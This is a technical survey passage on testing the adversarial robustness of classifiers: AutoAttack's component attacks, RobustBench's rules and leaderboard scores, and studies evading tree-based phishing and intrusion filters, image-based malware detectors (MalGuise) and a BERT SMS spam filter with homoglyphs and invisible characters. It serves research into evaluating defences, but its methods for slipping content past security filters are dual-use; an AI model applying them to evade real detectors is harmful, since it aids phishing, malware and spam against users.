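Here z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest outputs. The loss is negative when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. Multiplying every output by the same constant doesn't change the loss or its gradient, because the constant cancels from the fraction.

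AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and then with a targeted form of DLR, which aims at one wrong class t at a time:

Targeted DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2)

It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest outputs. The formula includes the fourth-largest output because the loss would otherwise be stuck at −1 whenever the target ranked third.

One published CIFAR-10 defence had outputs large enough to cause the problem. It classified 81.3% of clean images correctly and 79.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which made it look almost perfectly robust. With the targeted DLR loss, accuracy fell to 41.2%. Dividing the outputs by a constant before running ordinary PGD with cross-entropy also gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

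### FAB

The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), comes from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Unlike PGD, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class c and another class l as flat and estimates how far away it is. For L2 changes the distance is:

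d = |z_l − z_c| / ‖∇ₓz_l − ∇ₓz_c‖₂

FAB finds the points on this flat boundary nearest to the current image and to the original image. It moves to a weighted average of these two points, with a slight overshoot to help it cross the real boundary. Including the point nearest the original keeps the change small. If the model misclassifies the new image, FAB records it, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there.

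Output scaling does not affect FAB, because multiplying the outputs by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. FAB returns the smallest successful change it finds for each image, so a single run also estimates robust accuracy at every budget.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed the one part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. It needs only the model's score for each class. Unlike SPSA, it does not estimate a gradient from small probes either. It makes large random changes and keeps the ones that help. With an L-infinity budget, it works as follows:

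1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, adding +ε or −ε to each colour channel of each stripe at random.
2. Take the current side length for a square from a fixed schedule, and place the square at a random position.
3. Within the square, replace the existing change in each colour channel with +ε throughout or −ε throughout, again at random.
4. Clip any pixel values that fall outside the valid range, and query the model.
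5. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the best wrong class. Otherwise undo it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the model errs or the queries run out.

In AutoAttack, the squares initially cover 80% of the image, or 29 pixels on a side for CIFAR-10. Their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries, reducing the side to 4 pixels. The attack stops at 5,000 queries.

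The attack keeps the change to almost every pixel value at the limit of the budget throughout, where successful L-infinity attacks usually end up. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that image networks are particularly sensitive to stripes and uniform squares. On undefended ImageNet models, the attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier method.

### The re-test of published defences

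Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, leaving out defences with random components. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher than the original test, which used far more computation, with 180 restarts of PGD.

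Five of the models show why the test needs different kinds of attack. The figures are accuracies in per cent, at a budget of about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Defence | Original paper | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
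| Feature Scatter, CIFAR-10 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 |
| Modified training loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0 | 0 | 35.8 | 0 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

Every attack except targeted DLR failed badly on at least one model. At worst, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind the best attack on the same model, Square Attack was 70 points behind, and FAB was 59 points behind. Targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind. FAB found no adversarial examples against k-Winners-Take-All, whose outputs jump as the image changes, while Square Attack did better on that model than any gradient-based attack.

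Croce and Hein also adapted AutoAttack to defences with random components, by averaging 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD. In all nine of their tests on such defences, accuracy was lower than reported, and in seven the gap was more than 10 points. The accuracy of ME-Net with adversarial training fell from the reported 52.8% to 26.3%. Tramèr and colleagues had designed an attack on ME-Net by hand, and it left the version they tested with 32% accuracy, so an automatic test can sometimes match expert work.

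### What RobustBench admits

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced public leaderboards based on AutoAttack, each with one fixed perturbation budget. To enter a model, its developers must publish a paper and share the trained weights so that the organisers can run the test. The organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. If any other attack lowers a listed model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows that figure too.

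The rules exclude three kinds of model, which correspond closely to the three causes of gradient masking described by Athalye and colleagues:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs. Nobody can standardise the stand-in functions that BPDA needs, and gradient-free attacks are usually weaker.
- Models with random components. Averaging gradients is sometimes not enough, and the same image can get different labels on different runs, so even the meaning of robust accuracy changes.
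- Models that run an optimisation loop on each input before classifying it. Testers usually need a loss designed by hand.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to open entry. They plan to relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears.

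AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a model that the rules allow. It therefore prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. The k-Winners-Take-All model prompted this warning. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.5%, but running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.4%. The warning would have given a tester reason to run further attacks.

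### The best scores

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard listed 186 defended models across four tasks in July 2026. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Task | Budget | Models | Best accuracy under attack | Same model on clean images | Best undefended model on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
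| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

For comparison, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's re-test kept 44.0% accuracy, and the best model in March 2021 kept 66.6%. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so progress has either stopped or moved elsewhere.

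All four records belong to Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, who modified networks that others had already trained adversarially. Their method adds a filter at many points inside the network. If a signal a is within a set distance of its average value μ, the filter replaces it with μ, and otherwise leaves it alone:

a′ = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α·σ, and a′ = a otherwise

Here σ is the signal's standard deviation over the training images and α sets the width of the flattened range. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the image but can be exploited by an attacker. The filter raised the four scores by 1.6 to 2.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1.

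The filter's derivative is zero inside the flattened range, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter masks gradients. They also chose α to maximize measured robustness, which could fit the filter to the attack. They report that the models remained more robust than the originals under black-box attacks and under an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the filter, although the adaptive attack reduced accuracy slightly. The gain may therefore be partly real. The scores without the filter were only slightly lower in any case, at 73.7% for CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget.

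That 73.7% came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They measured how robustness grows with model size and training data, and predicted that it will level off at about 90%. From a small test with people, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would also level off near 90%, because some images no longer match their original labels. A perfect score on this task may therefore be impossible, even with a perturbation budget chosen to leave labels unchanged.

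### How much gradient-based attacks miss

Several results suggest that, on models the rules admit, gradient-based attacks find nearly all the adversarial examples within the stated budget. In Croce and Hein's re-test, targeted DLR alone came within one point of the full AutoAttack result on 21 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255. For the three best CIFAR-10 models in 2021, the developers had added another gradient-based attack to AutoAttack, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points.

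One MNIST model is proven to withstand every permitted change on at least 93.32% of test images, and AutoAttack left 93.96% correct. The model's true accuracy under attack lies between the two, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of images. It needed Square Attack to get this close; the best gradient-based attack alone left 94.88% correct.

Gradient-free attacks do much worse on ImageNet. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on two versions of the same network, one undefended and one with ordinary adversarial training. Nine transferred examples from substitute models, two relied on queries alone, and two combined queries with substitutes. The L-infinity budget was 4/255.

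Eleven of the 13 attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images against the undefended network. Against the defended network, the most successful of the 13 was Square Attack, at 16%, while the full AutoAttack succeeded on 44%. The success rate of LGV, a transfer attack that builds its examples on many variants of a substitute model, fell from about 90% on the undefended network to about 3% on the defended one. Giving the two combined attacks four times as many queries did not close the gap between the two networks.

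The same pattern held for stronger defences from the leaderboard. Against one of the best, a large network called Swin-L, AutoAttack succeeded on 26% of images, Square Attack on 9% and every other black-box attack on less than 2%. The transfer attacks were weak partly because most of them used undefended substitutes. Djilani and colleagues found that defended substitutes worked better against defended targets. When they added defended models to the substitutes for BASES, one of the combined attacks, its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, which was still less than half of AutoAttack's rate.

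These results make large-scale gradient masking unlikely in the adversarially trained models, but comparing success rates cannot rule out a few images on which only a black-box attack works. The conclusion depends on the leaderboard's rules, which exclude most models on which gradient-based attacks are known to fail.

Models that rank high under AutoAttack do not always rank high under other attacks. The second-ranked ImageNet model in the study combines a defended network with an undefended one to preserve clean accuracy. Several transfer attacks succeeded against it more often than against networks with ordinary adversarial training, which rank far lower under AutoAttack. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its undefended network resembles the substitute models that the attackers used.

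### What the leaderboard leaves untested

The leaderboard's attacks change pixel values within an L-infinity or L2 budget. Croce and colleagues listed possible additions: stickers placed on part of an image, changes to a few pixels, combinations of budgets, and distortions unseen in training. A separate leaderboard covers common corruptions such as blur and noise, but it averages accuracy over them instead of using the worst one for each image. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, because the changes they test may not represent all realistic attacks.

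Each leaderboard also uses a single budget, although Scionis and colleagues found that rankings can change considerably with the budget's size. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the CIFAR-10 models at L-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 0.3, nearly ten times the leaderboard's limit, and with L1 and L2 changes. It argues that testing with several norms exposes worst-case failures that testing with one misses. Failures at the largest budgets need careful interpretation, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images no longer match their labels even at 8/255.

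In the RobustBlack study, three of the black-box attacks succeeded on more than 20% of images against ordinary adversarial training at a budget of 16/255. The others still failed on most images, so a larger budget does not necessarily make a weak attack effective.

The leaderboard's rules exclude many practical defences, including systems that add random noise, clean each image with a long optimisation loop or round their inputs. Detectors that reject suspicious images do not fit either, because the test counts only correct labels. Anyone who relies on one of these defences still needs to test it with an attack designed for it.

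## Phishing, malware and spam classifiers

Many security filters are built from decision trees, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, so RobustBench's rules would exclude them. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that adversarial examples easily fool trees too, although the lack of gradients could lead people to believe that trees are more robust than neural networks. A badly chosen test can still make them look robust. Rajhans and Khawarev report in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) that a phishing detector looked almost perfectly robust under one gradient-free attack but failed on most inputs under another.

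### Why ZOO finds no direction

A decision tree puts an input through a series of comparisons and returns the number stored at the end of the path. An ensemble adds or averages the results of many trees. Suppose a phishing filter has two trees with one comparison each, and flags a page if the total is above zero:

| Comparison | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| The web address has more than 60 characters | +0.4 | −0.3 |
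| The web address has more than 3 dots | +0.5 | −0.4 |

A page whose address has 5 dots scores 0.9 whether the address is 75, 76 or 200 characters long. Cutting the address to 60 characters lowers the score to 0.2 in a single jump, and cutting the dots to 3 as well lowers it to −0.7, which gets the page past the filter. The score is constant between these jumps.

ZOO (short for zeroth-order optimization) needs a slope. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, designed it to attack neural networks using only their confidence scores. It estimates the gradient by finite differences, one input number at a time:

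ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / (2h)

Here f is the loss that the attacker wants to lower, eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i, and h is 0.0001. On the page above, raising or lowering the length by 0.0001 leaves the filter's total at 0.9, so the estimate is exactly zero. The estimate for the dots is also zero. The paper suggests that ZOO could in principle attack other kinds of classifier, but the convergence results it relies on assume a smooth function.

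### HopSkipJump and attacks built for trees

HopSkipJump avoids the problem because it uses only the final label, which does change at the boundary between two classes. As Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) describe it in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, the attack works as follows:

1. Start from any input that the model misclassifies, however far it is from the original.
2. Search along the line between the two inputs, halving the interval each time, until the current point is just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
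3. Add B small random changes u₁, u₂, … to this point, one at a time, and query the label for each.
4. Estimate the direction that leads further into the misclassified region, take a step that way, and return to step 2.

The estimate in step 4 is:

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δ·u_b) · u_b

φ is +1 if the model errs on the altered point and −1 if it does not, and δ sets the size of the changes. The average therefore leans towards changes that keep the model wrong.

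Each label carries little information, so the attack needs many queries. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the median L2 distance between the adversarial image and the original fell from 0.56 after 1,000 queries to 0.13 after 20,000.

HopSkipJump can do badly on tree ensembles even with enough queries. The boundary of an ensemble consists of the flat sides of many boxes, and the attack can get stuck in a corner where every small move leads to an input that is either correctly classified or further from the original. The attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) searches over the boxes instead. It describes an input by the leaf, or end point, that the input reaches in each tree. Starting from a misclassified input, it changes one leaf at a time and moves to the misclassified box closest to the original.

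On an MNIST ensemble with 200 trees per class, the leaf-based attack's changes were about twice the smallest possible size in the L-infinity norm, while HopSkipJump's were more than eight times that size. The leaf-based attack took about a quarter of a second per image, while an exact solver took 375 seconds to find the smallest change. A test that relies on HopSkipJump alone can therefore make a tree ensemble look much more robust than it is.

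### The Robustness Index and the tree results

Rajhans and Khawarev tested two kinds of tree ensemble, XGBoost and random forests. XGBoost builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds their outputs. A random forest trains its trees separately and averages their outputs. The data were phishing pages and three collections of network traffic, with every feature rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The attacker could change each feature by up to ε.

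They summarise accuracy over a range of budgets in one number, the Robustness Index (RI):

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

Acc(ε) is accuracy under attack at budget ε, and ε_max is 0.3. RI is the average accuracy over the range. A model that stays at 98% scores 0.98, and one that falls in a straight line from 98% to zero scores 0.49.

| Data | Model | Accuracy without attack | RI, ZOO | RI, HopSkipJump | RI, Square Attack |
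|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing pages | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Network intrusion | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Network intrusion | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| Smart-device traffic | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| Smart-device traffic | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
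| Encrypted traffic | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
| Encrypted traffic | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

ZOO barely affected XGBoost on three of the four datasets. Square Attack, which makes large random changes and keeps those that help the attack, brought XGBoost's RI below 0.5 on all four. The choice of attack can also reverse a comparison between models. On phishing pages, XGBoost looks more robust than the random forest under ZOO but far less robust under Square Attack, so a buyer who tested only with ZOO would pick the weaker filter.

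ZOO did better against random forests, which Rajhans and Khawarev attribute to averaging. A forest's output is still a series of steps, but averaging makes it smoother. The forests in the phishing and intrusion tests also had deeper trees, with up to 4,096 leaves each, compared with 64 for XGBoost. This probably helped ZOO by making the steps smaller and closer together.

ZOO remained a weak attack even with more computation. On phishing pages, raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change XGBoost's score. On the intrusion data, estimating the slope for all features instead of an eighth of them lowered the score from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the score under Square Attack.

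The study gave the attacks different numbers of queries. ZOO had 980 per phishing page at each budget and Square Attack had 150, so the difference does not explain why ZOO failed. HopSkipJump's scores are hard to interpret because it ran for eight rounds with 20 random changes each, far less than the thousands of queries its designers used. Square Attack's 150 queries are also few compared with the 5,000 in AutoAttack, so the true scores may be even lower.

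The samples were small, with 300 inputs for ZOO and Square Attack and 120 for HopSkipJump. With 300 inputs, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost is much larger. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, it averaged between 53 and 58 percentage points on every dataset.

None of the models in the table had adversarial training, so their low scores under Square Attack show a fault in testing with ZOO, not the failure of a defence.

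In a separate experiment, Rajhans and Khawarev enlarged the training data by a quarter with examples made using Square Attack, then retrained the models as a defence. XGBoost's RI on phishing pages rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. A tester who used only ZOO would have concluded that the defence did harm. The improvement under Square Attack was against the same attack used in training, and the random forest did not share it. Its RI on the same data fell from 0.769 to 0.720.

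### Why one step beat ten

The study also attacked a small neural network, whose gradients are available. On phishing pages, FGSM reduced RI to 0.610 in a single step, while PGD reduced it only to 0.725 in ten steps. PGD's weaker result was due to the attack's settings, though in other cases such a result can be a sign of gradient masking.

Each PGD step moved a feature by 0.01, so ten steps could move it by at most 0.10. The budget went up to 0.30, and FGSM applied all of it in a single step. At six of the ten budgets tested, PGD could not reach the limit even if every step went in the same direction. This short total distance is enough to explain the result, although Rajhans and Khawarev attribute it to the projection that returns PGD to the permitted range.

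Their follow-up test supports this explanation. On the intrusion data, FGSM gave an RI of 0.713. PGD gave 0.761 with steps of 0.01 and 0.679 with steps of 0.05, so with the larger steps it was stronger than FGSM, as expected. They recommend setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, but PGD can then reach the limit only if every step goes in the same direction.

### Malware detectors trained against one kind of attack

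In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested defended models against attacks the models had not been trained on. They started with a detector for Windows malware that adapts each month to new samples. It turns each program file into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. They trained six versions against PGD, which changes the image's pixels, and two against MalGuise, which changes the program itself.

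MalGuise picks a point where the program calls a function and redirects the call to a new section at the end of the file. That section contains the original call, some instructions that do nothing, and a jump back, so the program behaves as before. A tree search guided by the detector's score tries different places to patch, and applies up to six patches while keeping the file's growth within 5%.

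The results below are averages over five months and three alarm thresholds for the detector. The two PGD rows show results for the training variant that resisted PGD best.

| Attack used in training | PGD success at 8/255 | MalGuise success | Malware caught without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD at 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
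| MalGuise, on new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, on old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. Across the six detectors trained against PGD, MalGuise succeeded on 10.2% to 15.0% of samples, compared with 12.9% for the undefended detector, but results varied so much from month to month that these differences mean little. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to PGD altering every pixel slightly, while MalGuise alters a few places in the file.

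Protection also did not extend to a stronger version of the same attack. The detector trained at a budget of 2/255 let through 3.2% of samples when PGD used that budget and 75.9% when it used 8/255.

MalGuise's low success rate against the undefended detector should be interpreted with caution. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector that reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues suggest that the image network dampens small local changes, which leaves the search with little signal to follow. An attack designed for image-based detectors might do better. To make the success rates comparable, they attacked only malware that all nine detectors had caught. These samples are the easiest to recognise, so attacks on more typical malware could succeed more often.

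### A spam filter and unfamiliar changes to text

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly where protection stops, because the researchers deliberately left some attacks out of training. They trained BERT, a language model, to recognise spam text messages, then retrained it on messages altered in two ways, with extra letters and with invisible characters. For comparison, they trained another version on all nine of their attacks. The figures are the share of altered spam that each version caught.

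| Change to the message | No adversarial training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space inserted in a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Letter deleted | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Letters replaced with lookalikes from another alphabet | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The version trained on two attacks had not been trained on any of these changes. On the first three, and on two other kinds of visible substitution, it came within 2.3 points of the version trained on everything. Salman and colleagues conclude that protection transfers almost completely within a family of changes. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the filter already caught at least 94% of such messages without adversarial training, which left little room for improvement.

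Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different character codes, such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a". They were a real test for the filter because it works from the codes. Training on two other attacks nearly doubled the share of homoglyph attacks caught, so some protection carried over, but the share was still 19.8 percentage points below what training on homoglyphs achieved.

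All these figures may be too high for a determined attacker, because this was a static test that reused messages altered beforehand.

Combining different models helped with the unfamiliar attack. Salman and colleagues used the filter trained on two attacks alongside two other models and flagged a message if any of the three did. This caught 88.6% of the homoglyph spam but also flagged 2.9% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.3% for the original BERT filter alone. Li and colleagues propose the same rule for malware, with a separate detector trained on each kind of attack, but have not tested it.

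### Why a norm budget does not fit

An attacker can set each pixel of an image directly, but to get a program past a detector, they have to change the program, and the detector then computes its features from the result. The attacker usually cannot work backwards from a desired list of features to a program that has them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) discusses this as the inverse feature-mapping problem. Changing the real object also tends to alter features that the attacker did not target. In the phishing example, removing part of the web address to shorten it may also remove a dot.

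A limit on the size of feature changes can still allow changes that no attacker could make. In network traffic, the number of bytes and the number of packets constrain each other because packets have a limited size. An attack that changes the two independently can produce a record that no real connection could generate. The intrusion data also include the name of the network protocol, which Rajhans and Khawarev converted to a number. Adding a fraction to that number gives a value that matches no protocol. Their attacks ignored such constraints, so some of their reported successes may be impossible in practice. The same applies to PGD's 100% success against malware detectors, because the attack does not ensure that the altered image corresponds to a program that runs.

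The limit also excludes some changes that are easy to make, such as adding a large block of unused code to a program or replacing every "a" in a message with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. Both can greatly alter the numbers that a model receives.

Pierazzi and colleagues propose describing the attacker by four constraints instead:

- **Available transformations:** which changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
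- **Preserved semantics:** what has to keep working. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice this means passing a set of tests.
- **Plausibility:** whether the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the change survives steps that come before the classifier, such as the removal of unused code.

The last constraint can rule out an attack that works well in the laboratory. When Salman and colleagues sent altered messages between real phones, invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on both Android and iPhone. A third trick, which uses hidden control characters to reverse the order of the displayed text, failed because the sending app corrupted those characters. The researchers kept its scores for comparison with earlier work but dropped it from their threat model.

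Attacks that meet realistic constraints can still evade a defended model. The attack Pierazzi and colleagues built against Android malware detectors transplants code from other apps and meets all four constraints. In tests on a dataset of about 170,000 apps, it evaded both a well-known detector and a version hardened against attack, typically taking a few minutes per app.

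## ImageNet-UA and image distortions unseen in training

The spam study kept some attacks out of training to see how far protection carried over to them. Under the rules of ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for image classifiers, developers may not use any of the test attacks to build a defence. They must also let the attacker compute gradients, since defences that rely on masking them have proved ineffective. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark, and a 2023 revision added attacks and changed the scoring.

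The 2023 version contains 19 kinds of distortion. Eight make up the test, and developers may tune their defences only on the other 11. The code for all 19 is public, so the rule depends on developers' good faith. Even developers who follow it could try several defences on the eight test attacks and publish the best result, which would make those attacks less unforeseen.

### Gradient descent on hidden parameters

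An ordinary attack chooses how much to change each pixel. The benchmark's attacks instead choose the settings of a program that distorts the image. If A is the program and δ its settings, the attacker looks for:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(A(x, δ)), y )

Here f is the classifier, L is its loss on the correct label y, and the norm is L2 or L-infinity, depending on the distortion. Every operation in the program A has a usable derivative, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and improve δ step by step with PGD. The budget ε limits the settings, so the pixels can change far more than a usual L-infinity budget allows.

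The elastic attack warps the image. Its settings are a field of vectors V, one for each pixel. The new colour at position (i, j) is the original colour at (i, j) + V(i, j), blended from neighbouring pixels if that point falls between pixels. The attack smooths the field so that nearby pixels move together.

The snow attack starts with a grid that is mostly zeros. A filter turns each non-zero entry into a snowflake, and PGD adjusts the intensity of each flake.

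The JPEG attack works on the compressed form of the image. JPEG compression describes each small patch as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the weight of each pattern. The attack changes these weights within an L-infinity budget and converts the result back to pixels, using a differentiable version of the process.

The ImageNet-UA attacks distort images in ways unseen in training, but they all use gradients, the usual method, to search for those distortions. A model that masks its gradients could therefore score well without being robust, and the benchmark has no gradient-free attack to expose this.

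The attacks also get most of their strength from gradients. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with a random search of 1,000 tries per image, accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 7.2% under PGD. Optimising the distortions can also change which defence does better. They compared two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, one adversarially trained with L2 attacks and the other trained on randomly altered images, a method called AugMix. The AugMix version was more accurate than the L2 version under unoptimised distortions (59.1% against 43.2%) but less accurate under optimised ones (3.5% against 13.9%).

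### UAR and mUAR

The 2019 version scored a model M on each attack A at six distortion sizes, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet called ImageNet-100. The score is called Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR):

UAR(A, M) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack, and ATA is the accuracy of a strong network trained against attack A. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one whose developers knew the attack in advance. For the elastic attack, ATA falls from 85.9% at the smallest size to 22.5% at the largest and averages 67%. An undefended ResNet-50 scored 24.9 against this attack, so its accuracy averaged about 17%.

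mUAR averages UAR over six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor (which covers the image with a striped noise pattern). It leaves out L-infinity and L2, the attacks that developers most often train on.

Testing only a narrow range of distortion sizes can reverse the conclusion, according to OpenAI's post about the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019). One network trained against a different attack seemed to resist elastic warping at small sizes, and only large distortions revealed that it did not.

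Testing a model on the attack used in its training can be just as misleading. As the L-infinity training budget grew, UAR on L-infinity attacks rose from 46.4 to 88.1. mUAR improved up to a budget of 4/255 but declined from 8/255 onwards, going from 30.7 to about 42 and then down to 31.8. A developer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would therefore have chosen a network that was hardly better against other distortions than the one trained with the smallest budget.

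Training on L2 attacks worked better, raising mUAR to 50.7 from 14.0 for an undefended network. It helped against every attack except fog. Training on both L2 and L-infinity attacks took twice the computation and reached only 50.9. AugMix, which uses no attacked images, raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

### UA2 and the 2023 results

The 2023 version replaced mUAR with a plain average called Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2):

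UA2 = (1/8) Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f), summed over the eight test attacks

Each attack has one distortion size, ε_A. Low, medium and high distortion have separate scores, and the medium score is the main one. The figures below are percentages on the full ImageNet task, with four of the eight attacks shown separately. Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons on the image.

| Model | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Snow | Kaleidoscope |
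|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| DINOv2, large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 14.2 | 46.2 |

L2 and L-infinity adversarial training both raised the ResNet-50's UA2 but lowered its clean accuracy by at least 20 points. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but its lead here comes entirely from the JPEG attack. On the other seven attacks, the L2 version averages 10.2% and the L-infinity version 10.4%. L2 training also led on ImageNet-100, by 25.0% to 17.5%, which gives the recommendation some support.

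ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2 are modern networks that first learned from images without labels and had no adversarial training. Under the L-infinity attack, ConvNeXt-V2 gets every image wrong, yet its UA2 is almost twice that of the ResNet-50 trained against such attacks. This is possible because none of the eight test attacks can adjust each pixel independently. JPEG probably comes closest, and ConvNeXt-V2 scores zero on that too. Its UA2 comes from distortions such as elastic warping and a pattern of wood-like rings, on which it keeps 34.4%. Better general training seems to help with these. With 198 million parameters each, ConvNeXt-V2 scores 19.1% and its predecessor 10.6%. They differ mainly in the label-free training and a new normalisation layer.

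Average accuracy across the eight distortions can also hide complete failure on one of them. An attacker free to choose the distortion would use JPEG against ConvNeXt-V2 and succeed every time. Kaleidoscope alone reduces the L2-trained ResNet-50 to 0.3% accuracy. DINOv2 would keep at most 14.2% accuracy against such an attacker.

DINOv2's results also show signs of gradient masking. Quadrupling the L-infinity budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered its accuracy under PGD only from 16.7% to 14.4%. AutoAttack's two gradient-based attacks that maximise a loss reduced its accuracy to zero at both budgets. At 4/255, the same attacks lowered the accuracy of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

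The eight test attacks use ordinary PGD, so DINOv2's UA2 may also be too high. If its true accuracy under JPEG were zero, its UA2 would be 25.9%, almost the same as the 25.8% of ViT-base, a smaller network with L-infinity training. ViT-base also kept 57.1% accuracy under the L-infinity attack.

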